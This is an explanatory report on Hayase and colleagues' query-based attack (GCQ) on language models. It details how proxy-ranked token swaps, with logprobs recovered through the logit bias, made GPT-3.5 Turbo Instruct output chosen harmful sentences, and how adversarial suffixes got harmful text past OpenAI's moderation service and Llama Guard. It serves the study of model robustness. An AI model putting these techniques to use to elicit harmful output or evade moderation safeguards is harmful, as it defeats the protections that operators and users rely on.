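# Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation (Hayase et al., 2024) and the robustness of deployed language models

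## Why was it hard to attack a language model whose weights are secret?

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* is a paper by Jonathan Hayase of the University of Washington, Ema Borevković and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind. They posted it in February 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It describes a way to attack a language model when the attacker has no copy of it and can only send it text. The attack sends many slightly different inputs and uses the scores that come back to guide the search. The researchers used it to make a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo output the exact harmful sentences they had chosen in advance. They also got harmful text past two moderation classifiers, which are models that score text so that a service can flag or block it.

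### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy sampling, the software always picks the most likely token.

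The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. For a prompt *x* and a target text *y* of *H* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob, and the negative of the summed logprobs is the loss. If a model gives each of 16 target tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole target has a probability of about 0.19 and a loss of about 1.7. A loss of zero means the model is certain to write the target. The attacker cannot change the model, so they search for a prompt *x* that lowers the loss.

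A language model trained only on web text will readily produce abuse or dangerous advice, so developers train it further. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score well, including refusals of harmful requests. This changes the probabilities of outputs but doesn't remove any of them, so an insult that the model never writes in ordinary use still has some probability after any prompt, and a different prompt may raise it.

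Companies that sell access to their models mostly keep the weights, the billions of numbers that define a model, on their own servers. Customers send a prompt through an API and get text back. Some APIs return more than text. In early 2024, OpenAI's also reported the logprobs of the five most likely tokens at each position, and it accepted a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens before they are converted into probabilities. The five logprobs give an attacker much more information than the text alone, but they aren't enough by themselves to compute the loss of an arbitrary target, whose tokens may rank far below the top five.

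### Three ways to attack, and what happened with images

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the input so that the loss falls fastest. Without the weights, the attack is black-box and can take one of two forms. A transfer attack builds the adversarial prompt entirely on another model, called the surrogate, and then uses it on the target model. A query-based attack sends inputs to the target model during the search and uses its outputs to choose the next inputs.

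Researchers had studied these problems in image classifiers years before chatbots were a target. An adversarial input to a classifier is a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug.

Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, transferred between image classifiers much better than targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both with 100 photographs and five classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 labels. When they built untargeted images on one classifier and showed them to another, the second gave the right label for only 5% to 39% of them. With targeted images, the second classifier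 gave the chosen label 0% to 4% of the time. Their plots of the classifiers' decisions suggest a reason. The borders of the correct label lay in much the same place in every model, but the labels farther from the original image differed from one model to the next. An attacker who alters a photograph of a pug until one model mislabels it can therefore expect another model to mislabel it too, but can't predict which label that model will give.

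This was a weakness of the usual methods, and other methods did better. Liu and colleagues themselves built targeted images against four of five classifiers at once, and 11% to 46% of the images worked on the fifth. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports a 47% success rate between one pair of ImageNet models.

Querying the target worked much better. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated the gradient by raising a pixel's value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the confidence scores that the classifier returned. The Inception-v3 classifier takes 268,203 numbers as input, so estimating a single full gradient this way requires 536,406 queries. The attack therefore adjusted small batches of pixels at a time. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) instead searched directly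 for which pixel values to raise and which to lower, without estimating gradients. On 1,000 images, its targeted attack against Inception-v3 succeeded 99.9% of the time with a median of 5,373 queries. The white-box attack used for comparison succeeded 100% of the time.

Targeted attacks on image classifiers with secret weights took a few thousand queries and succeeded almost as often as attacks that used the weights. This was true only when the service returned scores. Moon and colleagues note that attacks that see only the final label typically needed up to a million queries per image.

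### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The same approach is hard to apply to text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one, so there are no small changes from which to estimate a replacement's effect. The number of possible prompts is also enormous, since every position can hold any token in the vocabulary.

In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) used queries to search among embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, and rounded each candidate to the nearest real tokens. With four to six tokens, they made an image generator draw dogs when the rest of the prompt asked for a mountain, and made a chat model give irrelevant answers. Many different outputs satisfy goals like these, and nobody had yet made a closed model produce one exact sentence this way.

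The advance that mattered most came in July 2023 and needed the weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request alone and adds a suffix of tokens, 20 in their main experiments, which usually ends up looking close to gibberish. Each round goes like this:

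1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position keep the 256 most promising tokens. With 20 positions that makes a shortlist of 5,120 single-token swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps from the shortlist at random and run the model forward on each resulting prompt, which gives its true loss.
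4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and start again from there, for 500 rounds.

The forward passes are needed because the gradient is only a linear approximation around the current token, and swapping the token moves too far for that approximation to be reliable. An older method, AutoPrompt, was almost identical, but in each round it chose one position beforehand and tried swaps only there. When the task was to make the open chat model Vicuna-7B produce an exact sentence, removing that restriction raised the success rate from 25% to 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was harder to attack, the rate rose from 3% to 57%.

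One run needs up to 256,000 forward passes, which is tolerable on the attacker's own hardware but a serious expense when each pass is a paid API call. The attacker needs the weights only to shortlist candidates, since choosing the best one requires just the loss. Hayase and colleagues built their attack on this difference.

Zou and colleagues wanted a model to comply with a request in any words, so they targeted only the opening of its reply, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Their theory was that a model that has begun by agreeing will usually carry on. They summed the loss over 25 requests and several open models so that one suffix would work across many requests and models. They then tested the finished suffixes on commercial models whose weights they had never had access to, using 388 new requests.

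| Target model (2023) | Request alone | One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (the model behind Bard) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Hayase and colleagues quote the figures in the last column, which are 46% for GPT-4, 66% for Bard and 2% for Claude. These are generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any one of the available suffixes worked, and for PaLM-2 if any of eight sampled answers did. They are also out of date. Every model in the table is from 2023, and Zou and colleagues told the companies before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working. The lasting result is that an automated search on a small open model could produce text that got around the safeguards of a large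 closed one.

### A jailbreak and an exact string

GCG's two kinds of result, compliant answers and exact sentences, are easy to confuse. Suppose a museum trains its chatbot never to insult visitors, and a visitor asks it to make fun of his hat. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the chatbot to comply, and any rude remark about the hat will do. In a harmful-string attack, the attacker has already written the remark, say "Your hat looks ridiculous", and needs the chatbot to output it word for word. If the chatbot answers "Your hat looks silly", only the jailbreak has succeeded.

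Making a model output an exact harmful string is much harder than jailbreaking it. A jailbreak can succeed with countless different responses, and once the first few words comply with the request, the model generates the rest without further help. To produce an exact string under greedy sampling, the attack must make every token of that string the most likely one at its position.

An attacker has more reason to care about a model's exact wording when software reads the output than when the output is an insult. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe an assistant that acts for its user by writing commands, which a parser turns into actions such as sending an email. Whoever controls the assistant's text controls those actions. In one experiment, a doctored image made a model that reads both pictures and text write a call to an email function, with the user's private conversation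 as the body and the attacker's address as the recipient. In another, the model had to print a link to a malicious site, and the researchers counted only exact matches because a garbled web address would not work. The attack was white-box and used images, so it does not show that text alone could do the same to a closed model, but it explains why Hayase and colleagues mention malicious plugin calls when they introduce exact strings.

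Hayase and colleagues tested their attack on Harmful Strings, which is part of AdvBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG. Another part of AdvBench is for jailbreaks. Harmful Strings contains sentences of abuse, threats, misinformation, and dangerous or illegal suggestions, from 3 to 44 tokens long and 16 on average. Zou and colleagues report 500 strings, while Hayase and colleagues use 574. The set measures how precisely an attacker can control a model's output, but it is only an analogy for the plugin case because the strings are sentences for people to read, not commands for a parser.

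### Where transfer stops

Hayase and colleagues set out to remove two limits of transfer attacks, one of which is the need for a good surrogate. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it something like a rough copy, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this was partly why their suffixes worked so well against GPT-3.5. Hayase and colleagues attribute the 2% success rate on Claude to a poor surrogate. That conclusion may be hasty, since suffixes built on the same open models reached 47.9% on Claude 1, and Zou and colleagues thought that a content filter in Claude's chat interface might have lowered the numbers. But the choice of surrogate clearly made a large difference. Against Claude 1, a suffix built on Vicuna alone succeeded 2.6% of the time, and adding Guanaco, another open model, raised the rate to 37.6%.

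An attacker who relies on transfer cannot tune the attack against the target. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success against the closed models rose over the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogate models kept falling slowly. An attacker who never queries the target cannot tell when to stop searching. Some targets, such as a company's in-house moderation classifier, may also have no comparable open model to start from.

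The other limit of transfer is that it gives no control over the exact words a model produces. It can get a closed model to comply instead of refusing, much as it could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. But when Hayase and colleagues built prompts on one open model and tried them on another, none produced its target string, even between two sizes of Vicuna.

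## How does the attack build a prompt from API queries?

GCG needs the target model's weights only to compute the gradients it uses to shortlist single-token swaps. It then chooses among those swaps by their loss, which an attacker can get from an API that reports probabilities. Hayase and colleagues therefore replaced the gradients with a ranking by an open model, the proxy, which runs on the attacker's own hardware. They then used the loss from the target model's API to choose from the shortlist. They call the attack Greedy Coordinate Query, or GCQ.

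The loss is again the negative logprob of the whole target text, and the attack succeeds when the target model writes that text under greedy sampling. A loss below about 0.69 guarantees success, because the whole text then has a probability above one half, so every token in it does too. The attack can also succeed at a higher loss, since greedy sampling picks the most likely token even if its probability is only 0.3.

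### One round of the search

GCQ keeps a buffer of the best prompts found so far. In the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, each prompt had 20 tokens and the buffer held 128 prompts. One round goes like this:

1. Take the prompt with the lowest loss from the buffer.
2. Make 8,192 variants of it. For each one, choose a position at random and put a random token from the vocabulary there.
3. Compute the loss of every variant on the proxy model and keep the 32 lowest.
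4. Score those 32 on the target model through the API.
5. Whenever a variant has a lower loss than the worst prompt in the buffer, put it in that prompt's place.

After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the best prompt in the buffer.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million single-token variants. The 8,192 candidates are a random sample of roughly 0.4% of them, and the attacker uses the API to score only 32 of those. This version does not use gradients, even from the proxy. The attacker runs the proxy forward 8,192 times, which takes computing time but no API calls.

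The paper's pseudocode differs from this description. Its loop draws only 32 variants, which would leave the proxy nothing to filter, whereas the text and the experimental settings both specify the larger batch. The paper is also unclear about what happens to a prompt after the search has tried its variants. The text describes the buffer as holding "unexplored" prompts, which suggests that the search removes each prompt as it uses it and moves to the next best if no variant improves on it. In the pseudocode, the prompt stays in the buffer, so the search would keep drawing new variants of the same prompt until one beat it, and the other 127 prompts would only set the score a new prompt must beat to enter the buffer. On either reading, GCQ never loses its best result, whereas GCG can, because it holds a single prompt and replaces it with each round's best variant even if that variant is worse.

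Different models divide text into tokens differently, so the search could settle on a token sequence that nobody can produce by typing. For example, it might choose the tokens "abc" and "def", while OpenAI's tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". Hayase and colleagues avoided this by converting each candidate back into text and splitting it again, using OpenAI's tokenizer for the target model and the proxy's own tokenizer for the proxy. They noticed no effect on the success rate.

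### Recovering the loss from five logprobs

To score a variant, the attacker needs the probability of every token in the target text, but OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. Hayase and colleagues got around this with the logit bias, which OpenAI lets customers set between −100 and 100 for each token. They raised the bias on the token they needed until it entered the top five, read its inflated log probability, and calculated what the value would have been without the bias. OpenAI blocked this method in March 2024 by changing the API so that the bias no longer affected which tokens the API listed.

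The calculation is exact. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Adding a bias to one token's score multiplies its weight by *e*^bias and leaves the weights of all the others unchanged. As Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, shows, the bias therefore multiplies the token's odds by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{1-p_{\text{biased}}} = e^{\text{bias}} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}}$$

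Solving for the true probability gives the formula in the GCQ paper:

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{p_{\text{biased}} + e^{\text{bias}}(1 - p_{\text{biased}})}$$

Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.001 and the attacker applies a bias of 6.91. Since *e*^6.91 is about 1,000, the bias raises the odds from about 1 in 1,000 to about even, and the API reports a probability of about 0.50. Putting 0.50 back into the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 500), or about 0.001.

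The attacker has to choose the bias before knowing the token's probability. If the bias is too small, the token stays out of the top five, and if it is too large, the reported probability is so close to 1 that rounding destroys the information. With a bias of 30, the token in the example would have a reported probability within a ten-billionth of 1, and the formula depends on that difference. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proved a more general version of the formula, for several biased tokens at once, and found it severely unstable in practice for this reason.

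In GCQ, each variant differs from its parent by one token, and the search has already scored the parent, so the parent's probability for the target token is a good estimate of the variant's. The attacker sets the bias to minus the logarithm of this estimate. If the estimate is right, the reported probability is about one half, whatever the true value. The token still appears in the top five as long as its true probability is at least about a fifth of the estimate, because its biased probability is then above one sixth, and six tokens can't all be above one sixth. Hayase and colleagues report that their first choice of bias worked more than 99% of the time. When it failed, they searched for a better one.

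*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month, solved the same problem differently. It describes a jailbreak attack that also combines a proxy model with queries to the target. The attack applies a large bias, such as 30, to a token and compares that token with the model's usual first choice, which is still in the top five. The bias changes the total by which the model divides every token's weight, but that total is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out of the difference between their logprobs. This avoids the rounding problem but takes a second call, without the bias, to learn the first choice's normal logprob.

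After March 2024 an attacker could still use a slower method from *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The API still let the bias change which token the model wrote, so a caller could look for the smallest bias that made the wanted token come out first. That bias equals the gap between the token's score and the top score. A binary search finds it by halving the range of possible values with each call. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested a search of this kind, which took ten queries per value, while GCQ had usually needed one.

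### What it costs to score one prompt

Even with the top-five method, scoring was expensive because each token of the target text needed its own API call. OpenAI's API accepted only one set of biases for a whole reply, and a bias that suits one position is usually wrong for the next. In each call, Hayase and colleagues added all the earlier target tokens to the end of the prompt.

For a 20-token prompt and a 10-token target, the first call sends 20 tokens and gets one back. The second sends 21 and gets one back, and so on up to the tenth, which sends 29. For a prompt of *p* tokens and a target of *t* tokens, the total is

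$$pt + \frac{t(t+1)}{2}$$

which here is 200 + 55 = 255 tokens. An API that reported logprobs for text the customer supplied, as OpenAI's had until about September 2023, would have needed one pass over 30 tokens. The cost also grows faster than the length of the target: a 20-token target takes 610 tokens to score.

Scoring 32 variants against the 10-token target takes 8,160 tokens per round. A full GCG run, with up to 256,000 evaluations, would take about 65 million tokens. GCQ therefore uses the proxy to discard many variants before the attacker pays to score any.

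Hayase and colleagues saved roughly another 30% by stopping early. A token's negative logprob is never below zero, so further tokens can't lower the loss. Suppose the worst prompt in the buffer has a loss of 9, and a new variant's first three target tokens contribute 4, 3.5 and 2. The variant's loss is at least 9.5, so it can't enter the buffer, and the attacker can skip the other seven calls, using 66 tokens instead of 255. Hayase and colleagues give this saving as their main reason for having a buffer.

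GCQ's early stopping never discards a variant that would have entered the buffer. PAL is more aggressive and drops a variant as soon as the model's most likely token differs from the target, unless that variant got at least as far as every other in the batch. This saves more calls, but Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that it can discard the variant with the lowest loss over the full text. GCQ's rule is more cautious partly because its buffer is so large. Hayase and colleagues found that the worst prompt in the buffer usually had a loss at least 3 higher than the best, so GCQ has to score many mediocre variants almost to the end.

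### Starting from the answer

The pseudocode fills the buffer with random prompts, but Hayase and colleagues found that it worked much better to start with the target text repeated until it filled the prompt. They cut off any excess at the left, so that the prompt ended with a complete copy. If "Your hat looks ridiculous." takes five tokens, a 20-token prompt holds it four times. For an eight-token target, the prompt would be the target's last four tokens followed by two full copies.

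This works because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. A model that has just processed a sentence several times gives a high probability to that sentence again. For 28% of the targets, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the text from this starting prompt alone, so no search was needed. For the others, the search started from a prompt that already made the target fairly likely. The trick is weaker when the target is longer than the prompt, because not even one full copy fits.

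### Doing without the proxy

Hayase and colleagues also built a version that uses no local model. They reasoned that the gradient in GCG is a weak guide, so an attacker could ignore it, try random swaps, and keep any that lower the loss on the target model. This takes many queries, so they changed how the search allocates them.

GCG spreads its 512 candidates over all 20 positions, about 26 to each. Unlike AutoPrompt, the proxy-free version tests the positions before choosing one. It tries a single random swap in each, which takes 20 queries, then tries more random tokens only in the position where the loss fell most. One swap is a noisy test, since the result depends on which token was drawn. Even so, Hayase and colleagues could make the second batch of swaps much smaller than GCG's without making the attack less successful. The same change also helps an attacker who has gradients, and it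 roughly halved the number of queries GCG needed.

PAL's experiments support the idea that gradients matter less than GCG's design suggests. Sitawarin and colleagues improved GCG in several ways and ran the improved attack on Llama-2-7B with and without gradients, trying to make the model output a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by the request. After 1,000 rounds, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with gradients and 78% of the time with random candidates. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%. However, the improved attack also had a better-chosen target text, so comparing 94% with 78% is the fairer measure of what gradients add.

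The proxy-free search needs only a loss to minimize, so it can also be used against moderation classifiers. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and flagged each category whose score exceeded a threshold. Hayase and colleagues added a suffix to the harmful text and used the sum of the scores as the loss. They didn't need the logit bias or the thresholds, which OpenAI does not publish.

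### A proxy is not a surrogate

GCQ differs from a transfer attack in that the target model's outputs determine the final choice in each round. The two are easy to confuse because both can use an open model on the attacker's computer, and Hayase and colleagues sometimes call GCQ's proxy model a surrogate.

| Attack | How the attacker shortlists swaps | How the attacker picks the winner |
|---|---|---|
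| GCG, white-box | Target model's gradients | Target model's loss |
| GCG, transfer | Surrogate's gradients | Surrogate's loss |
| GCQ with a proxy | Proxy's loss on random swaps | Target model's loss |
| GCQ without a proxy | One trial swap per position | Target model's loss |
| PAL | Proxy's gradients, then its loss | Target model's loss |

A poor proxy model can make a transfer attack fail completely. In this attack, a proxy that ranks the variants badly wastes some queries on useless ones, but the attacker still uses the target model's own loss to choose which to keep. Hayase and colleagues could therefore use Mistral 7B as their proxy against GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it is a base model with no refusal training and they considered it unsuitable for a pure transfer attack.

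Attacks on image classifiers had already combined a local model with queries in this way. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) used the gradient of a local surrogate model to guide their queries to the target. Their attack needed far fewer queries than earlier methods and succeeded more often.

A good proxy still helps a lot. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL with and without one on 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, which they treated as a closed model, using at most 25,000 queries per request. The attack produced harmful answers to 48% of the requests with a proxy and 26% with random candidates. They also tried training the proxy on the target's replies during the attack to make the two models more alike. This raised the success rate on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 78% to 84% but lowered it on Llama-2-7B from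 48% to 42%. Each change amounts to only three of the 50 requests.

GCQ's best-known result, getting GPT-3.5 Turbo to output exact sentences, therefore depended on a local model, even though the prompts were not transferred from it. The evidence that queries alone can be enough comes from Hayase and colleagues' proxy-free attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B and the two moderation classifiers.

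## What did the experiments show, and how far do the numbers reach?

In the main experiment, from early 2024, Hayase and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914 write each of the 574 harmful sentences word for word. They had only API access to the model, used Mistral 7B as the proxy, and allowed at most $1 of API use per sentence. An attempt succeeded if the model produced the exact text under greedy sampling. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the sentences with a budget of 10 cents each, and on 86.0% with 20 cents. The whole run cost $80, or about 14 cents a sentence.

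Most of the failures were on long target sentences. The prompts had 20 tokens, and the success rate was 97.9% for targets of up to 20 tokens. The rate fell steeply as targets approached and passed that length. Hayase and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: long targets had a weaker starting prompt, and the prompt had too few tokens to steer the model through a longer text. They retried the 39 failed targets longer than 20 tokens, using 40-token prompts and a limit of $2, and all 39 succeeded at a mean cost of 41 cents. A 40-token prompt can hold any sentence in the set, so the longer prompts removed both obstacles, and the rerun doesn't show which one mattered.

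The $80 total is only a rough guide to what the attack costs. If the 39 long failures each used up their $1, they account for almost half of it, and a typical success cost much less than 14 cents. But the total leaves out the computer that ran the proxy. For PAL, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that a full run of 25,000 queries against GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $1.45 for the API and $2.15 for a rented graphics card. GCQ uses its proxy even more heavily, scoring 64 times as many variants on it per round.

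### Prompts that stop working

The API did not always return the same result for the same prompt, even with the random seed fixed and the temperature at zero. Hayase and colleagues scored one prompt against an eight-token target 1,000 times, and the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068. They don't know why. This variation hardly affects the search because it is tiny compared with the spread of losses in the buffer.

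After the search is over, a small fluctuation can change the output if the right token is only slightly ahead of the next most likely token at some position. Sitawarin and colleagues found in their own runs that the API's answers were more stable when the gap between the two most likely tokens was larger, and they designed their attack to aim for such a gap, which GCQ does not do.

Hayase and colleagues retried each successful prompt once, and 519 worked again, which they report as about 90%. That percentage is out of all 574 sentences, including some the attack hadn't solved, so the rate among prompts that had worked before was probably a little higher. With only one retry per prompt, the rate is an average, and it would be about the same whether each prompt works nine times in ten or a tenth of them never work again.

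### How much came from the starting prompt

The starting prompt produced 161 of the sentences (28%) by itself, so the other 413 give a better idea of what the search contributed. At 20 cents, the search had solved roughly 333 of those 413, or about 81%.

Even that 81% depended on a good starting point. Hayase and colleagues reran the attack on the first 20 sentences, starting from random prompts, and it succeeded on two. The sample is small, but the drop is far too large to be chance. They concluded that a cheap attack needs a good starting point and that attacks on text are still weak compared with attacks on images. For images, the starting point barely matters, and trying another random one usually adds a few percentage points.

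This dependence makes the choice of target important. The paper mostly calls the model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which most readers will take to mean the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but the "instruct" version was a different product. According to OpenAI's model page, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* works only with the older Completions interface, not with Chat Completions. OpenAI explains that the older interface takes a free-form string, while the chat interface takes a list of messages.

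A completion model given four copies of "Your hat looks ridiculous." would naturally continue with a fifth. A chat model receives the four copies as a user's message and has to reply, and it may well ask what the user wants. Starting from repeated text is therefore likely to be much less effective on a chat model, and because the search did so badly without a good start, we can't assume the 86% carries over. Hayase and colleagues did not run GCQ on a production chat model. They also don't report how often the instruct model would have written the sentence if asked to, which would have been a useful baseline.

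### Open models, and the comparison with transfer

In the experiments on open models, each attack could use as many queries as a full GCG run, up to 256,000. Hayase and colleagues put this at nearly 400 times what they allowed on the closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which implies about 650 scored prompts per sentence for that model.

Vicuna was easy to attack with full access to its weights, though less so at larger sizes. The smallest Llama 2 chat model was considerably harder to attack than the largest Vicuna. Hayase and colleagues then used one size of Vicuna as a proxy to guide the attack on another, while still taking the final loss from the target. The 13-billion-parameter model guided attacks on the 33-billion model almost as well as the target's own gradients did. But it was a poor proxy for the 7-billion model, and the 7-billion model was a poor proxy for the larger ones, so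 a proxy from the same family isn't necessarily a good one.

The comparison with transfer used Vicuna-13B as the local model and Vicuna-7B as the target. Replaying finished prompts from the local model on the target produced none of the exact sentences, while GCQ produced 38.8% of them. This gap is good evidence that querying the target helps, because both methods used the same local model. But 38.8% is less than half of GCQ's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, where the local model came from an unrelated family. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was an unusually easy target.

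Hayase and colleagues also tried AutoDAN, a 2023 jailbreak method that starts from hand-written jailbreak prompts and improves them with a genetic algorithm. At its default settings, which correspond to about 128 rounds of GCQ, it produced at most one of the 574 sentences. Its designers built it to make a model comply in any words, so the result shows that AutoDAN is nearly useless for eliciting exact strings, but not which method is better at jailbreaking.

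Later work suggests that the 0% for transfer may not hold generally. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write prompts likely to produce a given target sentence. They first trained it on ordinary prompts and replies with the order reversed, then rewarded it for prompts that made the target sentence more probable on Llama-3.1 8B. With 25 attempts per sentence, it got the exact text from Llama for 98.8% of the same 574 sentences. The prompts were in readable English, and in some runs the attacking model learned mainly to ask Llama to repeat the sentence.

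Li and colleagues then replayed these prompts on closed chat models without further search. GPT-4o wrote the exact sentence for 9.4% of the targets when the prompt was in the user's message and 10.6% when it was in the system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 11.9%. Hayase and colleagues had written that eliciting specific outputs "is not feasible for transfer attacks". That was true of the gibberish prompts they tested, which are fitted closely to one model. Models interpret a plain request in much the same way, and it sometimes works on a model the attacker has never queried. Still, a success rate of about a tenth is low for an attacker who needs one particular sentence.

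### Without a proxy

Hayase and colleagues compared the proxy-free search with GCG on Vicuna-7B by counting how many times each attack needed the target model's loss. By that measure, the proxy-free search did about 30% better than the original GCG, which supports their view that an attacker doesn't need gradients.

Hayase et al. ran Vicuna on their own hardware, so a loss query cost them almost nothing. Their plots for this experiment extend to 50,000 queries. At OpenAI's listed prices for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct ($1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens), scoring 50,000 prompts against a 16-token target one token at a time would cost about $35. Many targets would need fewer queries, but the $1 limit from the main experiment would cover only around 1,400.

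Neither group tried a search without a proxy on a production text generator. Sitawarin and colleagues left GPT-3.5 Turbo out of their random-search tests, saying they had skipped some settings to limit cost. The claim that an attacker can control a commercial model's exact words with queries alone is therefore a plausible extrapolation from these papers.

### Getting past moderation classifiers

The moderation experiments are the stronger evidence for attacks without a local model, because one of the targets, OpenAI's text-moderation-007, was a real commercial service. It was free to use, so Hayase and colleagues counted requests, each holding up to 32 texts, instead of dollars. An attack succeeded if the classifier did not flag the sentence in any category with the suffix attached.

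Hayase et al. ran the attack in two ways. The per-string attack searched for a new suffix for each sentence, while the universal attack searched for one suffix that would work on all of them. For the universal attack, they drew 20 sentences at random, searched for the suffix with the lowest average score across those 20, and tested it on the other 554. A universal suffix takes much longer to find because every candidate has to be scored on 20 sentences, but an attacker can then reuse it without sending any more queries.

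The success rates include sentences that needed no attack, because the classifier failed to flag 197 of the 574 sentences (34%) even without a suffix. Hayase and colleagues disclose this but don't give separate rates for the rest. The last column below is this report's calculation from their figures. It assumes that 34% of the test sentences in each experiment were unflagged from the start and that adding a suffix never caused the classifier to flag one of them.

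| Attack on text-moderation-007 | Requests | No flags, all sentences | No flags, sentences first flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-string, 5-token suffix | 10 per sentence | 83.8% | 75% |
| Per-string, 20-token suffix | 10 per sentence | 91.4% | 87% |
| Universal, 5-token suffix | 40,000 in total | 94.8% | 92% |
| Universal, 20-token suffix | 2,000 in total | 99.2% | 98.8% |

The correction matters for the quick attacks but hardly at all for the best one. The per-string rates kept rising after ten requests, reaching nearly 100% after about 50 requests with 20 tokens and after about 500 with five tokens.

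Llama Guard 7B, Meta's open moderation model, was somewhat harder to fool than OpenAI's. After 320 queries per sentence, which score as many texts as ten requests to OpenAI, the attack had succeeded on 59% of sentences with five-token suffixes and 87% with 20-token ones. The gap between the two classifiers narrowed with more queries. The paper shows the share of sentences that Llama Guard missed without a suffix only as a line on a plot, so it is harder to correct these rates for those misses.

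The test sentences are so short that a 20-token gibberish suffix usually makes up more than half of the classifier's input. Its success is therefore less surprising than it would be on a full page of text. The five-token result is more impressive because the suffix is a smaller share of the input, although it took 20 times as many requests. All the test sentences came from the same collection as the 20 used in the search. Hayase and colleagues did not test whether the suffix would hide a long document or a different kind of harmful text.

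### PAL and the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo

PAL is the closest thing to a test of the method on a production chat model, although its goal was a jailbreak rather than an exact string. Sitawarin and colleagues again used 50 harmful requests, with up to 25,000 queries for each. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each answer would help someone do the harmful thing, not just whether the model was willing to answer, and then settled their disagreements.

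PAL's abstract gives a success rate of 84% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its introduction gives 74%. According to the results table, the figures are for different versions of the model, one from June 2023 (0613) and one from November 2023 (1106). The difference is five requests out of 50. Both figures are based on human judgments of the answers, and both come from runs that also trained the proxy on the target's replies during the attack. The table also records how often the model reproduced the target opening, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", word for word.

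| GPT-3.5 Turbo version | Proxy trained during the attack | Harmful answer | Exact opening | Mean cost to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | No | 78% | 28% | $0.24 |
| 0613 | Yes | 84% | 18% | $0.40 |
| 1106 | No | 70% | 16% | $0.53 |
| 1106 | Yes | 74% | 12% | $0.88 |

The abstract compares PAL with "4% for the current state of the art", but that figure applies only to Llama-2-7B. The competing method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses one language model to write and revise jailbreaks for another. It reached 80% on the older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58% on the newer. Comparing PAL with the 80% figure still slightly favors PAL, because Sitawarin and colleagues counted a success if any answer during the search was harmful, while the 80% comes from TAP's own paper, where only the highest-rated answer for each request was judged.

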